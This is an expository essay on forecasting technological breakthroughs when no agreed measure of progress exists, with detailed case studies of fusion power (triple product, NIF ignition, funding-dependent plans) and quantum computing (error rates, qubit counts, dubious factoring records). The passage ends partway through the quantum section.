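# Forecasting breakthroughs when no agreed measure of progress exists

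## What is missing when a technology has no agreed measure of progress?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will be available, when, and how well they will perform. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its military. The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), traces the discipline's modern form to a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces called *Toward New Horizons*. Much of the work since then has followed one of two approaches. Some forecasters extend a record of past improvement. Others ask experts, often using the RAND Corporation's Delphi method, in which panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own.

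Extending a past record is the easier approach to test, but it only works if someone has recorded the right thing. Forecasters had plenty of numbers for fusion power, quantum computing, machine translation and the protein folding problem (here, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence), but could not use them to predict a reliable date. Solar panels are a useful contrast.

### Extending a curve

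In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. From 1980 on, the price of solar modules fell by roughly 10 percent a year, and a steady percentage fall appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A performance curve is a record of one number like this over time, extended forward. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

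To assess how far an extrapolated trend can be trusted, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the step after a bad year starts from wherever that year ended. In an ordinary regression on time, the cost would instead return to the old line.

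To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest cost and applied the average yearly change of the past m years τ times over. Two errors enter. If each yearly shock has variance K², the shocks of the coming τ years add up to a variance of τK². The average yearly change is also only an estimate from m observations, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which multiplies its variance by τ². The sum is:

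expected squared error ≈ K² (τ + τ²/m)

With 20 years of data, the bracketed term is 6.25 at a horizon of 5 years, 40 at 20 years and 120 at 40 years. When the horizon is as long as the record, half of the expected squared error comes from uncertainty about the trend. At longer horizons, as when forecasting a young technology decades ahead, most of it does.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using earlier cost data to forecast later costs that were already known. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made every possible forecast from six-year windows of data, which gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simplest version predicts, apparently because a year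 of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for this with one extra parameter closed the gap. They chose the parameter to fit the errors, so the agreement in overall size is a weak test, but the fact that a single value fitted nearly all twenty horizons is stronger evidence.

They forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10 percent a year, and gave a probability of about 5 percent that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. With the same inputs, the uncorrected formula gives a little over 1 percent.

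The test makes the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The results therefore apply to technologies that did keep improving, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have identified in advance. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, found a similar division among forecasts made in 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication had come true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the sustained trends that computing and communication already had in 1967. Experts without such a trend to work from have not obviously done better. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three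 for several decades.

Forecasters can also base predictions on experience, measured by cumulative production, instead of time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, unit cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 products and found it about as accurate as the simple time trend. Production of most of these products had grown exponentially, so cumulative production and time were nearly interchangeable as predictors. Lafond (2025) reviews a decade of this work in *Forecasting technological progress*.

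Neither version is much use without historical data. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) applied learning curves to water electrolysis, a way of making hydrogen that is still at an early stage of deployment. They varied one assumption, whether manufacturers of different designs in different regions learn from one another or separately, and plausible choices produced widely different cost projections. Cost is a good measure here, but the short record leaves the trend (the second term of the formula) uncertain, and forecasters cannot yet tell which model of learning applies.

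### What has to be in place

Farmer and Lafond work through a case in which a curve does give a date. Suppose a rival technology costs a third as much as solar modules and is not getting cheaper. If module prices fall 10 percent a year, solar catches up in about 11 years. The forecast has four ingredients. The target, the achievement whose date is in question, is for solar to undercut the rival. The proxy measure, the number people can track today as a sign of how near the target is, is the module price. The threshold, the value of the proxy at which the target counts as reached, is the rival's price. The fourth ingredient is a trend that persists until the two prices meet.

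Agreement on a measure is a matter of degree, and even solar, which is near the favorable end, meets these conditions only roughly. The cost of solar electricity depends not only on the price of a module but also on installation, sunshine, interest rates and eventually storage. Partly for that reason, Farmer and Lafond compared solar with a hypothetical rival. They also had trouble finding units that stay the same over time. Television sets, for example, improved so much that the price per set does not measure the same thing in different decades. They write that excluding every doubtful series would have left them with little data.

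It is harder to check in advance whether a trend will persist. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change. According to LessWrong's overview of technological forecasting, there is also a purely mathematical difficulty, because an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of an S-curve, which rises, slows and levels off at a ceiling. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fitting techniques tend to place the ceiling too low, and can still do so after 30 percent of the curve is visible.

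Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the S-curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and built a forecasting method. Its central forecasts are typically right to within a factor of two, even when they start at 5 percent of the eventual level. But these curves record the adoption of technologies that already worked, so the result has little bearing on when something will work for the first time. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, adds that S-curves are regularities in past data and do not by themselves explain why a technology spreads.

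### Four ways to lack a measure

People who complain that a technology has no agreed measure of progress may have quite different problems in mind.

Different measures of progress in quantum computing can rank the same machines differently. One machine can have more qubits (the units in which it holds information) than another and still make more errors in each operation, so two forecasters who follow different measures can arrive at different dates. Each could use the formula above to calculate an honest margin of error, but neither margin would cover the disagreement, because each forecaster assumes that their own measure is the right one to follow.

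Fusion has a good measure of progress toward a self-sustaining reaction, but not toward a working power plant. Physicists combine the density and temperature of the fuel with the time for which it holds its heat, and they know roughly what value a self-sustaining reaction requires. That value doesn't show whether a plant could withstand years of radiation or sell electricity at a price anyone would pay. A performance curve could at best predict when the reaction will be achieved, so the plant needs a separate forecast.

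Protein structure prediction had a sound measure of progress. A regular blind contest scored predicted structures against structures that laboratories had measured, and after years of slow gains the scores jumped. Forecasters call a jump far above the earlier trend a discontinuity. The formula fails here because a forecaster who estimates K from quiet years will conclude that a large jump is nearly impossible, and will be more confident in that mistaken forecast when the earlier record is more regular.

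Researchers commonly scored machine translation systems by how many short runs of words their output shared with a human translation. This score was convenient, but a system can raise it while still getting the meaning of a sentence wrong. Someone could therefore forecast the score exactly and learn little about when people would be able to rely on the translations.

Forecasters of artificial intelligence face the same worry on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of that field, reports that language models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to more than 86 percent in 2024, close to the level of human experts. It concludes that the relation between such scores and general intelligence remains unclear. It also notes that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their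 goal, which is known as Goodhart's law, and that exam questions have turned up in the models' training data.

"No agreed measure" describes a different problem in each field. In quantum computing, people disagree over which number to follow. In fusion, they have no comparable number for the later stages. In protein structure, the trend was a poor guide, and in machine translation, the score was a poor stand-in for the goal. More years of data (a larger m) would do little to solve any of these problems, because they would reduce the error in estimating a trend without showing whether it is the right trend or whether it will last.

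### Forecasting without a curve

A forecaster without a usable curve can still estimate how likely an event is. A small example makes the vocabulary easier to learn. Suppose a couple has hired a builder to replace their kitchen and wants to know whether they will be cooking in it by June 1.

People use "probably" for anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain, so a probability forecast gives a number instead, such as 60 percent. The couple then needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. If the stove works on June 1 but half the tiles are missing, one of them may count the kitchen as finished and the other may not. Technology forecasts are often similarly ambiguous. The National Research Council recounts that a 1964 RAND study asked experts to list breakthroughs that were urgently needed and "feasible within the next 50 years". Someone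 checking the answers in 2014 would have had to decide whether a breakthrough that nobody achieved had still been feasible.

To arrive at the 60 percent, the couple might ask how the builder's last ten kitchens went. Those ten jobs are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. If four of them finished on time, the base rate is 40 percent. Forecasting from a reference class is called taking the outside view. The couple could object that their kitchen is smaller than most, that the cabinets have already arrived and that the plumber is free in May. Reasoning from details like these is called taking the inside view. The two views often disagree, as they do here. The outside view is also difficult because someone has to choose the reference class. Ten kitchens by this builder, all kitchens in the city and all building work in old houses may have three different base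 rates. For a technology with few close relatives, the forecast can depend largely on which reference class is chosen.

The builder may also have a roadmap, which is a list of the remaining steps, each of which somebody knows how to carry out. The couple can add up the steps, though any of them can overrun. If the builder opens a wall and finds damp that no one can explain, the list is incomplete, and the couple will probably expect a longer wait. Informed people have often reasoned the same way about technologies for which nobody could list the steps.

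The remaining term, calibration, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 60 percent chance, about 60 percent of them happen. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) checks calibration on 2,393 predictions, for the years 2005 to 2023, of whether particular technological capabilities would advance. The researchers grouped the predictions by probability and compared each group with the share of advances that followed. When they gave their model twenty additional indicators about the products on the market, it became overconfident in its higher-probability predictions and, in most years, worse at ranking capabilities by how likely they were to advance.

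For a quantity such as a cost, the equivalent test is whether outcomes fall below a given figure 30 percent of the time when the forecaster gave that a 30 percent chance. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that forecasts of wind turbine costs were somewhat too high by this test, but chance could explain the difference.

Both checks need many outcomes. Farmer and Lafond had thousands of forecast errors because costs change every year. The first working fusion plant can arrive only once. If a forecaster had given it a 20 percent chance of arriving by that date, its arrival would not prove the forecaster wrong. Evidence about whether to trust such a forecast has to come from the same forecaster's other predictions or from the histories of other technologies.

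## Why did forecasts of fusion power miss although the physics was measured?

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Researchers have had an agreed physical measure of progress since the 1950s, and for a quarter of a century it improved faster than Moore's law. Yet no fusion plant sells electricity, and several of the dates planners set for one have passed. The forecasts missed partly because the measure covers only the burning fuel, and partly because large improvements needed larger machines, so forecasters also had to predict budgets.

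### How physicists measure progress

The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At tens of millions of degrees, the mixture is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and no solid wall can hold it. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. In laser fusion, a laser pulse crushes a small fuel pellet, which burns in roughly a ten-billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

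In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out how well a reactor would have to hold its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace the argument and extend it to real experiments. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can stay behind to heat the plasma. The number of reactions per second in a cubic meter grows with the square of the density n and with a factor R that depends on the temperature T. If each helium nucleus carries energy ε, and the fuel is half deuterium and half tritium, the helium supplies heat at a rate of n²Rε/4. The plasma contains 3nT of heat per cubic meter. If it leaks that amount in a time τ, called the energy confinement time, it loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Leaving out radiation, the helium makes up for the loss when:

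n τ ≥ 12 T / (R ε)

Multiplying both sides by T gives a condition on the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time:

n T τ ≥ 12 T² / (R ε)

Physicists measure T in keV (one keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius). Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, R rises about as fast as T², so the right-hand side hardly changes and a single number can serve as the threshold. With radiation included, the threshold for a uniform plasma is lowest at 14 keV, where it is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. A plasma above this threshold heats itself without outside help, which is one meaning of ignition.

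"Lawson criteria" usually refers to the two requirements for ignition, a high enough temperature and a high enough nτ. Lawson's own requirement was lower, because he wanted only a useful reactor. He assumed that it could turn a third of its heat into usable energy. The fuel then has to release about two units of energy for every unit put in, so that a third of the three-unit total can replace the unit put in.

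The triple product describes the state of the plasma, while gain compares the fusion energy released with the energy supplied. Scientific gain, or Q_sci, is the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that reaches the plasma chamber or the laser target. A Q_sci of 1 is scientific breakeven. Wall-plug gain divides the same fusion energy by the electricity drawn from the grid, so it also accounts for losses in the lasers or heaters. Wurzel and Hsu regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight.

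### Where the measures part ways

For most of fusion's history, a forecaster could treat the triple product and the gain as two measures of the same progress. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) shows where this assumption fails. The table lists some of the experiments it compiles. TFTR was a tokamak at Princeton, JET was a European tokamak in England, and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser laboratory in California.

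| Experiment | Date | Triple product (10²⁰ keV·s/m³) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | May 1994 | 5.3 | 0.28 |
| TFTR | February 1995 | 7.9 | 0.16 |
| JET | October 1997 | 4.7 | 0.63 |
| NIF | August 2017 | 170 | 0.03 |
| NIF | August 2021 | 160 | 0.69 |
| NIF | December 2022 | not used | 1.51 |
| NIF | April 2025 | not used | 4.13 |

TFTR's shot of February 1995 still holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, yet JET got four times the gain from a much lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu point to the temperature. TFTR's plasma was at 43 keV, far above the range in which the triple product tracks gain, and extra heat at that temperature raises the triple product without adding fusion reactions in proportion. Temperature can't fully explain the difference, since TFTR's shot of May 1994 was just as hot and had a lower triple product but a higher gain. A plasma can also be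 too cold for the triple product to track gain. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes magnetized fuel, reached a triple product above 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV. That value looks like breakeven on a chart of records over time, but the plasma was much too cold for the comparison to hold.

The NIF figures are harder for a forecaster to use. Between 2017 and 2021, the triple product fell slightly while the gain rose more than twentyfold. Once the fuel ignites, it blows itself apart sooner, so the confinement time drops just as the experiment starts to work. The triple product has fallen further in the best shots since then, and Wurzel and Hsu stop using it for NIF after August 2021.

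That shot is also why "ignition" at NIF has two dates. On August 8, 2021, the hot center of the pellet heated itself strongly enough for the burn to spread into the colder fuel around it, which is ignition by a physical definition. But the fuel released only about 70 percent as much energy as the laser delivered. A 1997 National Academies review, noting that researchers did not agree on what the word meant, had defined ignition as fusion energy greater than laser energy. NIF met that definition in December 2022. A forecaster who had predicted ignition by the end of 2021 would have been right under the physical definition but wrong under the review's. The gap was only 16 months because both thresholds lie on the same steep part of the curve. The eighth and best shot above breakeven in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, in April 2025, had a gain of 4.13.

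### Two curves that gave the wrong date

From the Soviet T-3 in 1969 to TFTR in 1995, the record triple product for tokamaks rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has a projected triple product about nine times TFTR's record. Extending the trend in 1995 would have put that level at around 2000. Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's result for 2039, and no tokamak in their tables has beaten TFTR's record since 1995.

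The lack of a larger machine, not the physics, held fusion back after 1995. A larger plasma holds its heat longer, and ITER's design calls for a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, against TFTR's 0.28. Governments signed the agreement to build ITER only in 2006. Solar power had an advantage because buyers with special needs paid for panels when they were still very expensive, and their purchases supported the next improvement. Fusion has no electricity to sell until its development is complete, so every point on its progress curve depends on a funding decision. JET ran again with deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023 and set records for the total energy from one shot, but its operators were preparing for ITER and did not try to beat the gain of 1997.

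Extrapolating NIF's gain would have led a forecaster to predict breakeven too late. Gain rose about tenfold between November 2013 and February 2021, from 0.009 to 0.09, a pace that would have reached breakeven in 2028. NIF reached it in December 2022, after an eightfold jump in gain in the six months to August 2021. Gain stays small until ignition and then rises sharply, because only about 0.6 percent of the laser energy ends up in the hot center of the pellet, and the fuel cannot release as much energy as the laser delivers unless the burn spreads from there. Someone who understood this would have expected a jump but could not have predicted its date from the theory. As late as September 2022, a NIF shot with slightly more laser energy than the August 2021 shot reached a gain of only 0.59.

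Physicists could not always predict the plasma behavior they measured. In 1982 they discovered that a tokamak plasma, when heated enough, switches into a state called H-mode, which retains heat much better. For decades they could observe the switch but not reliably calculate how much power it takes. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that a Swiss team has published a model that does so. The missing physics did not always make fusion harder, since H-mode helped and no plan from the 1970s could have included it.

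### From a burning plasma to a power plant

A plant has to run its own heaters or lasers before it can sell anything. Wurzel and Hsu define engineering gain as the electricity delivered to the grid divided by the electricity the plant feeds back to itself. Suppose that the plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, and that a fraction η of the electricity it feeds back reaches the plasma or target as heating. Then:

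engineering gain = 0.4 η (Q_sci + 1) − 1

Wurzel and Hsu assume an efficiency η of about 0.7 for a tokamak. At scientific breakeven, such a plant would generate only 56 percent of the electricity it consumed. It would start to produce a surplus at a scientific gain (Q_sci) of about 2.6. For laser fusion, which wastes more energy, they expect an η of about 0.1. At that efficiency, even a plant with NIF's gain of 4.13 would generate only a fifth of the electricity it consumed. Their rule of thumb is that η times Q_sci should be at least 10, which means a Q_sci of roughly 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for laser fusion.

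Better measurements could in principle improve this energy forecast, but the harder problems for a forecaster are not in the formula. The neutrons carry four fifths of the energy, and they damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Tritium is scarce and decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so a plant must breed its own by letting neutrons react with lithium in a surrounding blanket. None of the experiments in the table did this. The plant must also run reliably, compete on cost and satisfy regulators, and technicians must be able to inspect and repair parts that people can't safely approach.

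Wurzel and Hsu call these considerations "equally important" and independent of the Lawson criteria. The choices of private fusion companies support this view. Most have chosen designs that have so far reached lower temperatures and triple products than tokamaks or laser fusion, because they expect those designs to be cheaper to build or easier for the public to accept. That would be a strange choice if the triple product measured the distance to a power plant. The companies may be wrong about the costs, but no existing performance curve would show it.

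### Dates that depended on money

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) was the most careful early attempt to forecast when a fusion plant would be built. It treated the budget as an unknown, setting out five funding paths, which it called Logics, and giving each its own date for a demonstration reactor.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
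|---|---|---|
| I | Research at a steady, arbitrary level | Possibly never |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | As much as the program could use | Around 1990 |

The planners put the total cost from 1978 onward at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $75 billion at today's consumer prices. In Logic III, their reference case, TFTR would lead to an ignition test reactor, then an experimental power reactor, and then the demonstration plant. They also planned a separate machine for engineering research, so they did not assume that good plasma physics would be enough. They warned that the plan was "not a roadmap to be followed blindly", and that the date depended on how optimistic one was about the physics and how much risk the program accepted. They wrote that they could not say in general whether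 the faster paths were riskier, since haste adds risk and a larger budget removes some.

The United States built TFTR but none of the three machines planned to follow it. Later planners aimed for a demonstration plant by about 2025. In 1996 the program gave up that schedule too, because it required budget increases that were no longer realistic.

People who quote the 1976 plan as a failed prediction of fusion by 1998 leave out its funding condition. Its forecasts had the form "if funding follows this path, a plant will run by this date". Logic III's funding condition was never met, so its forecast was never tested. Logic I described steady research that might never lead to a plant, which is closer to what happened. A reader in 1976 who wanted a single date would have had to estimate the probability of each Logic, which depended on Congress and the price of oil as much as on plasma.

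### Dollars away or years away

Supporters of fusion often go further and say that fusion power always required a certain amount of money, and that it was delayed because nobody spent it. The stalled tokamak curve and the abandonment of the American schedule in 1996 both fit this account.

ITER is the main evidence that lack of money does not fully explain the missed forecasts. Its partners, who include the European Union, the United States, China and Japan, have been paying for its construction for more than fifteen years, and its dates have still slipped. A 2004 encyclopedia article placed ITER in the 2010s. By 2020, its first burning plasma was scheduled for 2035 at the earliest, and Wurzel and Hsu now give 2039. Some of this delay is typical of huge international projects. But the 1976 planners would have had to build several unprecedented machines one after another, and ITER's delays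 suggest that even full funding would not have kept them on schedule.

The $15 billion figure in this defense was an estimate made before anyone had run a reactor-scale plasma or a tritium-breeding blanket, and cost estimates for first-of-a-kind projects tend to be low. More money would very plausibly have brought fusion sooner, but no successful case supports the claim that a particular sum would have brought it by a particular year. A forecaster can reasonably accept the first claim and give the second little weight.

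### Forty years of "years away"

According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to test it in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated the years until fusion, separated the estimates for a first demonstration plant from those for commercial plants, and looked for a trend. They conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that scientists now expect fusion in 17.8 years.

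Takeda and colleagues' straight-line fits have slopes of −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial ones. (One sentence of their text swaps the two figures, but their table and the next sentence have them the right way round.) The slope would be zero if the joke were literally true and the expected wait never changed. It would be −1 if researchers had settled on a date and kept to it, because the wait would then shrink by one year every year. On the trend they report, the expected wait for a demonstration plant fell by only two and a half years per decade.

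Neither slope differs significantly from zero (p ≈ 0.21 and 0.17), so the straight-line fits do not refute the joke. The demonstration data do count against a fixed date, which would give a slope of −1. Their published fit implies a standard error of about 0.19, so the estimated slope is nearly four standard errors from −1. For commercial plants, the gap is just under two standard errors.

Takeda and colleagues rely more on curved fits, which are statistically significant. In these, the expected wait for a demonstration plant lengthens until the early 2000s and then shortens. They report waits of 19.3, 28.3, 27.8 and 17.8 years at ten-year intervals. Counting back from 2022, the last year of the data, puts these estimates in 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, and the expected plants in 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by almost three decades between 1992 and 2012, then did not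 change over the next ten years. That last decade is evidence of a change in opinion, though the date could have stopped slipping for reasons other than technical progress, such as the arrival of private companies with ambitious schedules.

The data are weaker than the p-values suggest. Of the 26 entries for commercial plants, 11 do little more than repeat the joke. One is a book whose stated purpose was to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, but the review counts it as a forecast of 50 years. The number in the joke has also fallen, from 50 in the entries from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and to 30 from 2018 on. This change accounts for some of the apparent rise in confidence about commercial fusion, but not all of it, since the longest waits, around 80 and 70 years, come from assessments published in 2004 and 2005.

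The entries for demonstration plants include fewer jokes but mix different targets. One refers to the first burning plasma, which would produce no electricity, and another to when engineers might finish a design. Without common resolution criteria, the average forecast can change because people were predicting different things.

Only a few of the statements are specific and old enough to check. A 2016 article said that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away, and it has not arrived. A 2000 article put a demonstration plant at least 25 years away, and a 2006 article put commercial fusion at least 20 years away, and both were right. A 1989 report gave 2015 as the earliest date for large-scale commercial use and 2030 or later as more probable, which also still stands. The cautious forecasts have done better so far, but "at least 25 years" is an easy forecast to get right, because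 it would be right even if fusion power were impossible.

### SPARC and the company dates in late 2026

The next important test will probably be SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Devens, Massachusetts. Its high-temperature superconducting magnets produce stronger fields, which can hold a denser plasma in a smaller machine. If SPARC works, it will show that a tokamak can pass breakeven without being as large as ITER, and each new point on the curve will cost less.

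SPARC had not started by the end of August 2026, and there was no sign that it had started by the end of November. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying SPARC was about 80 percent complete. A few days later, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that operation would begin "in coming months". Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's projected results for 2027 and note that its schedule, like ITER's, has slipped since their first paper.

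Shankland makes a good case for a scientific gain above 1, even allowing for its source. The design aims for a gain above 10, which leaves a wide margin. The company's chief scientist recalls that outside physicists seriously doubted only whether anyone could build the magnets, and the company has now tested 13 of the main coils. The machine could reach breakeven either with its magnets at full strength or with weaker fields and the plasma in H-mode, so success does not depend on the switch to H-mode. The triple product is well suited to this kind of forecast because the target is a state of the plasma, the threshold is known and the machine is mostly built.

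Much less evidence supports the company's forecast for a power plant. Shankland writes that breakeven will prove that the company has the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations for ARC, its planned plant. By the formula above, however, a tokamak at breakeven would still use more electricity than it made. At a gain of 10, it would send about twice as much electricity to the grid as back into the machine, but that gain is half of what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant needs. A successful run of SPARC also would not show how long ARC's walls will last or whether ARC can breed enough tritium.

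Money for fusion is less scarce than it was. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes the company's latest funding round as the largest for any fusion company since its own $1.8 billion round in 2021. The company has now raised $4 billion in total, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026). That is about a twentieth of the 1976 estimate in today's money, although the company inherits decades of publicly funded research and the 1976 sum covered several competing designs. If lack of money was the main obstacle to fusion, the next ten years should provide clearer evidence of it than the last fifty did.

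In a 2022 industry survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Trabish reports that experts remain divided over how soon fusion could be commercial. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that Commonwealth Fusion Systems applied in June 2026 to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s. Unlike most of the statements in the Takeda review, the application specifies a company, a plant and a decade, so anyone can check in 2040 whether the plant delivered power.

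## Which numbers show how close a useful quantum computer is?

A quantum computer stores information in objects that follow the laws of quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. It would be no faster than an ordinary computer at most tasks, but for a few it could finish in days a calculation that an ordinary computer could not practically do. Fusion researchers had one good measure of progress, though it did not cover everything a power plant would need. Quantum researchers have a very clear target, but their several measures of progress toward it disagree. The estimated amount of hardware needed to reach the target has also fallen twentyfold in six years, so a forecaster has to predict both how much hardware will be needed and how quickly the machines will improve.

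The usual target is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a number 2,048 binary digits long. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum method that would find them efficiently. The online guide *Timelines* recommends this target because a machine either produces the correct key or doesn't, which leaves little room for dispute about whether a forecast came true.

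### Qubits, gates and errors

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, but it can be in a combination of 0 and 1 instead of just one or the other. A program changes qubits by applying gates, which are elementary operations on one or two qubits at a time. Contact with the surroundings destroys the combinations, and gates sometimes go wrong. When Sevilla and Riedel reviewed the field in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), the best experiments could apply only about 1,000 gates before an error became likely, while factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions.

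The remedy is error correction. Engineers spread the information of one qubit over many physical qubits, and the group acts as a single, more reliable logical qubit. Repeated checks on neighboring physical qubits reveal where errors have crept in without disturbing the stored information. The extra qubits bring errors of their own, however, so the scheme helps only if the hardware's error rate is below a critical level. That level is about 1 percent for the surface code, the most studied scheme for superconducting machines. For a two-qubit gate error rate p below it, Sevilla and Riedel use the approximation:

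logical error rate ≈ √10 p (p / 0.01)^((d − 1)/2)

Here d is the code distance, which measures how large an error the code can withstand. At a gate error rate of 0.1 percent, raising d by two makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable. At 0.5 percent, the same step only halves the logical error rate. Each logical qubit takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits in their version of the code, so small differences in gate quality turn into very large differences in machine size. They ask for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ and put the requirement for RSA-2048 at about 4,100 logical qubits. Their formula then gives:

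| Gate error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 46,800 | 192 million |
| 0.1% | 3,969 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

### What each measure leaves out

Companies announce the number of physical qubits more often than any other figure, and it is the easiest to compare. By itself, it is nearly useless for predicting when the target will be reached, because the number of qubits required in the table varies about fiftyfold with the error rate.

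The error rate alone is no better, because a laboratory can achieve a very low one with just two qubits. Even qubit count and error rate together can mislead, because they leave out connectivity, meaning which qubits can interact directly. Sevilla and Riedel point out that a thousand separate pairs of excellent qubits would score well on both measures, although no program could use them as one computer. In their data, machines with more qubits than was typical for their year also tended to have higher error rates, which suggests that designers trade qubit count against error rate. The evidence for this was much weaker among superconducting machines alone.

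IBM has promoted a measure called quantum volume, which tests a whole machine. Testers run random programs that use n qubits for n layers of gates, and find the largest n at which the machine gives mostly correct results. The quantum volume is 2ⁿ. Its advantage over a simple qubit count is that adding poor qubits does not raise it. But going from 10 usable qubits to 11 doubles the score, so modest progress looks dramatic. Testers also check the results by simulating the same programs on an ordinary computer, which becomes impossible for the machines that matter most. The test also involves no error correction, which a useful quantum computer depends on.

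The number of logical qubits is the closest of these measures to the target, but it means little without their error rate. A logical qubit that fails once in 10,000 operations is a good experimental result, but it is not reliable enough for a program with billions of operations. The number is also a doubtful basis for extrapolation. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Why Scaling Logical Qubits Gets Harder* that different engineering obstacles appear at each stage between 100 and 100,000 logical qubits.

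### The largest number factored

The largest number factored so far is probably the worst proxy measure currently available, although it seems a natural choice because the goal is to factor a large number.

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched the published records using a program for a 1981 home computer, an abacus, and a dog that barked three times (3 is a factor of both 15 and 21). The joke has a serious basis, because in 2024 researchers claimed to have factored RSA-2048 numbers on a quantum device but chose numbers whose two prime factors were only 2 or 6 apart. If the factors are x − k and x + k, their product is x² − k². Here k is 1 or 3, so anyone can find x by adding k² to the product and taking the square root. Gutmann and Neuhaus estimate that the home computer would need about 16 seconds for this calculation.

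Other experimenters simplified the circuit by using the factors they already knew. This reduced the number of qubits needed to factor 15 from 8 to 2, and to factor 21 from 10 to 2. The same method can "factor" a 20,000-digit number with two qubits.

Informed people disagree about the largest number a quantum computer has factored. Gutmann and Neuhaus treat the factoring of 15 in 2001 and of 21 in 2012 as the least dubious cases, and describe a 2019 attempt at 35 as a failure. Schneier on Security's *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025) cites their paper but gives 35 as the largest number legitimately factored. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who has produced many of the leading estimates of what factoring requires, does not accept even 21.

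*Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (Gidney, 2025) explains why the record has barely moved. Shor's method consists mostly of multiplying repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by the number being factored. For 15, the multipliers can be 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, the first multiplication always takes almost no work, and multiplying by 4 only rearranges the binary digits because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and almost every one takes a lot of work. The circuit for factoring 15 used 21 two-qubit gates, while Gidney's circuit for factoring 21 needs 2,405, about 115 times as many.

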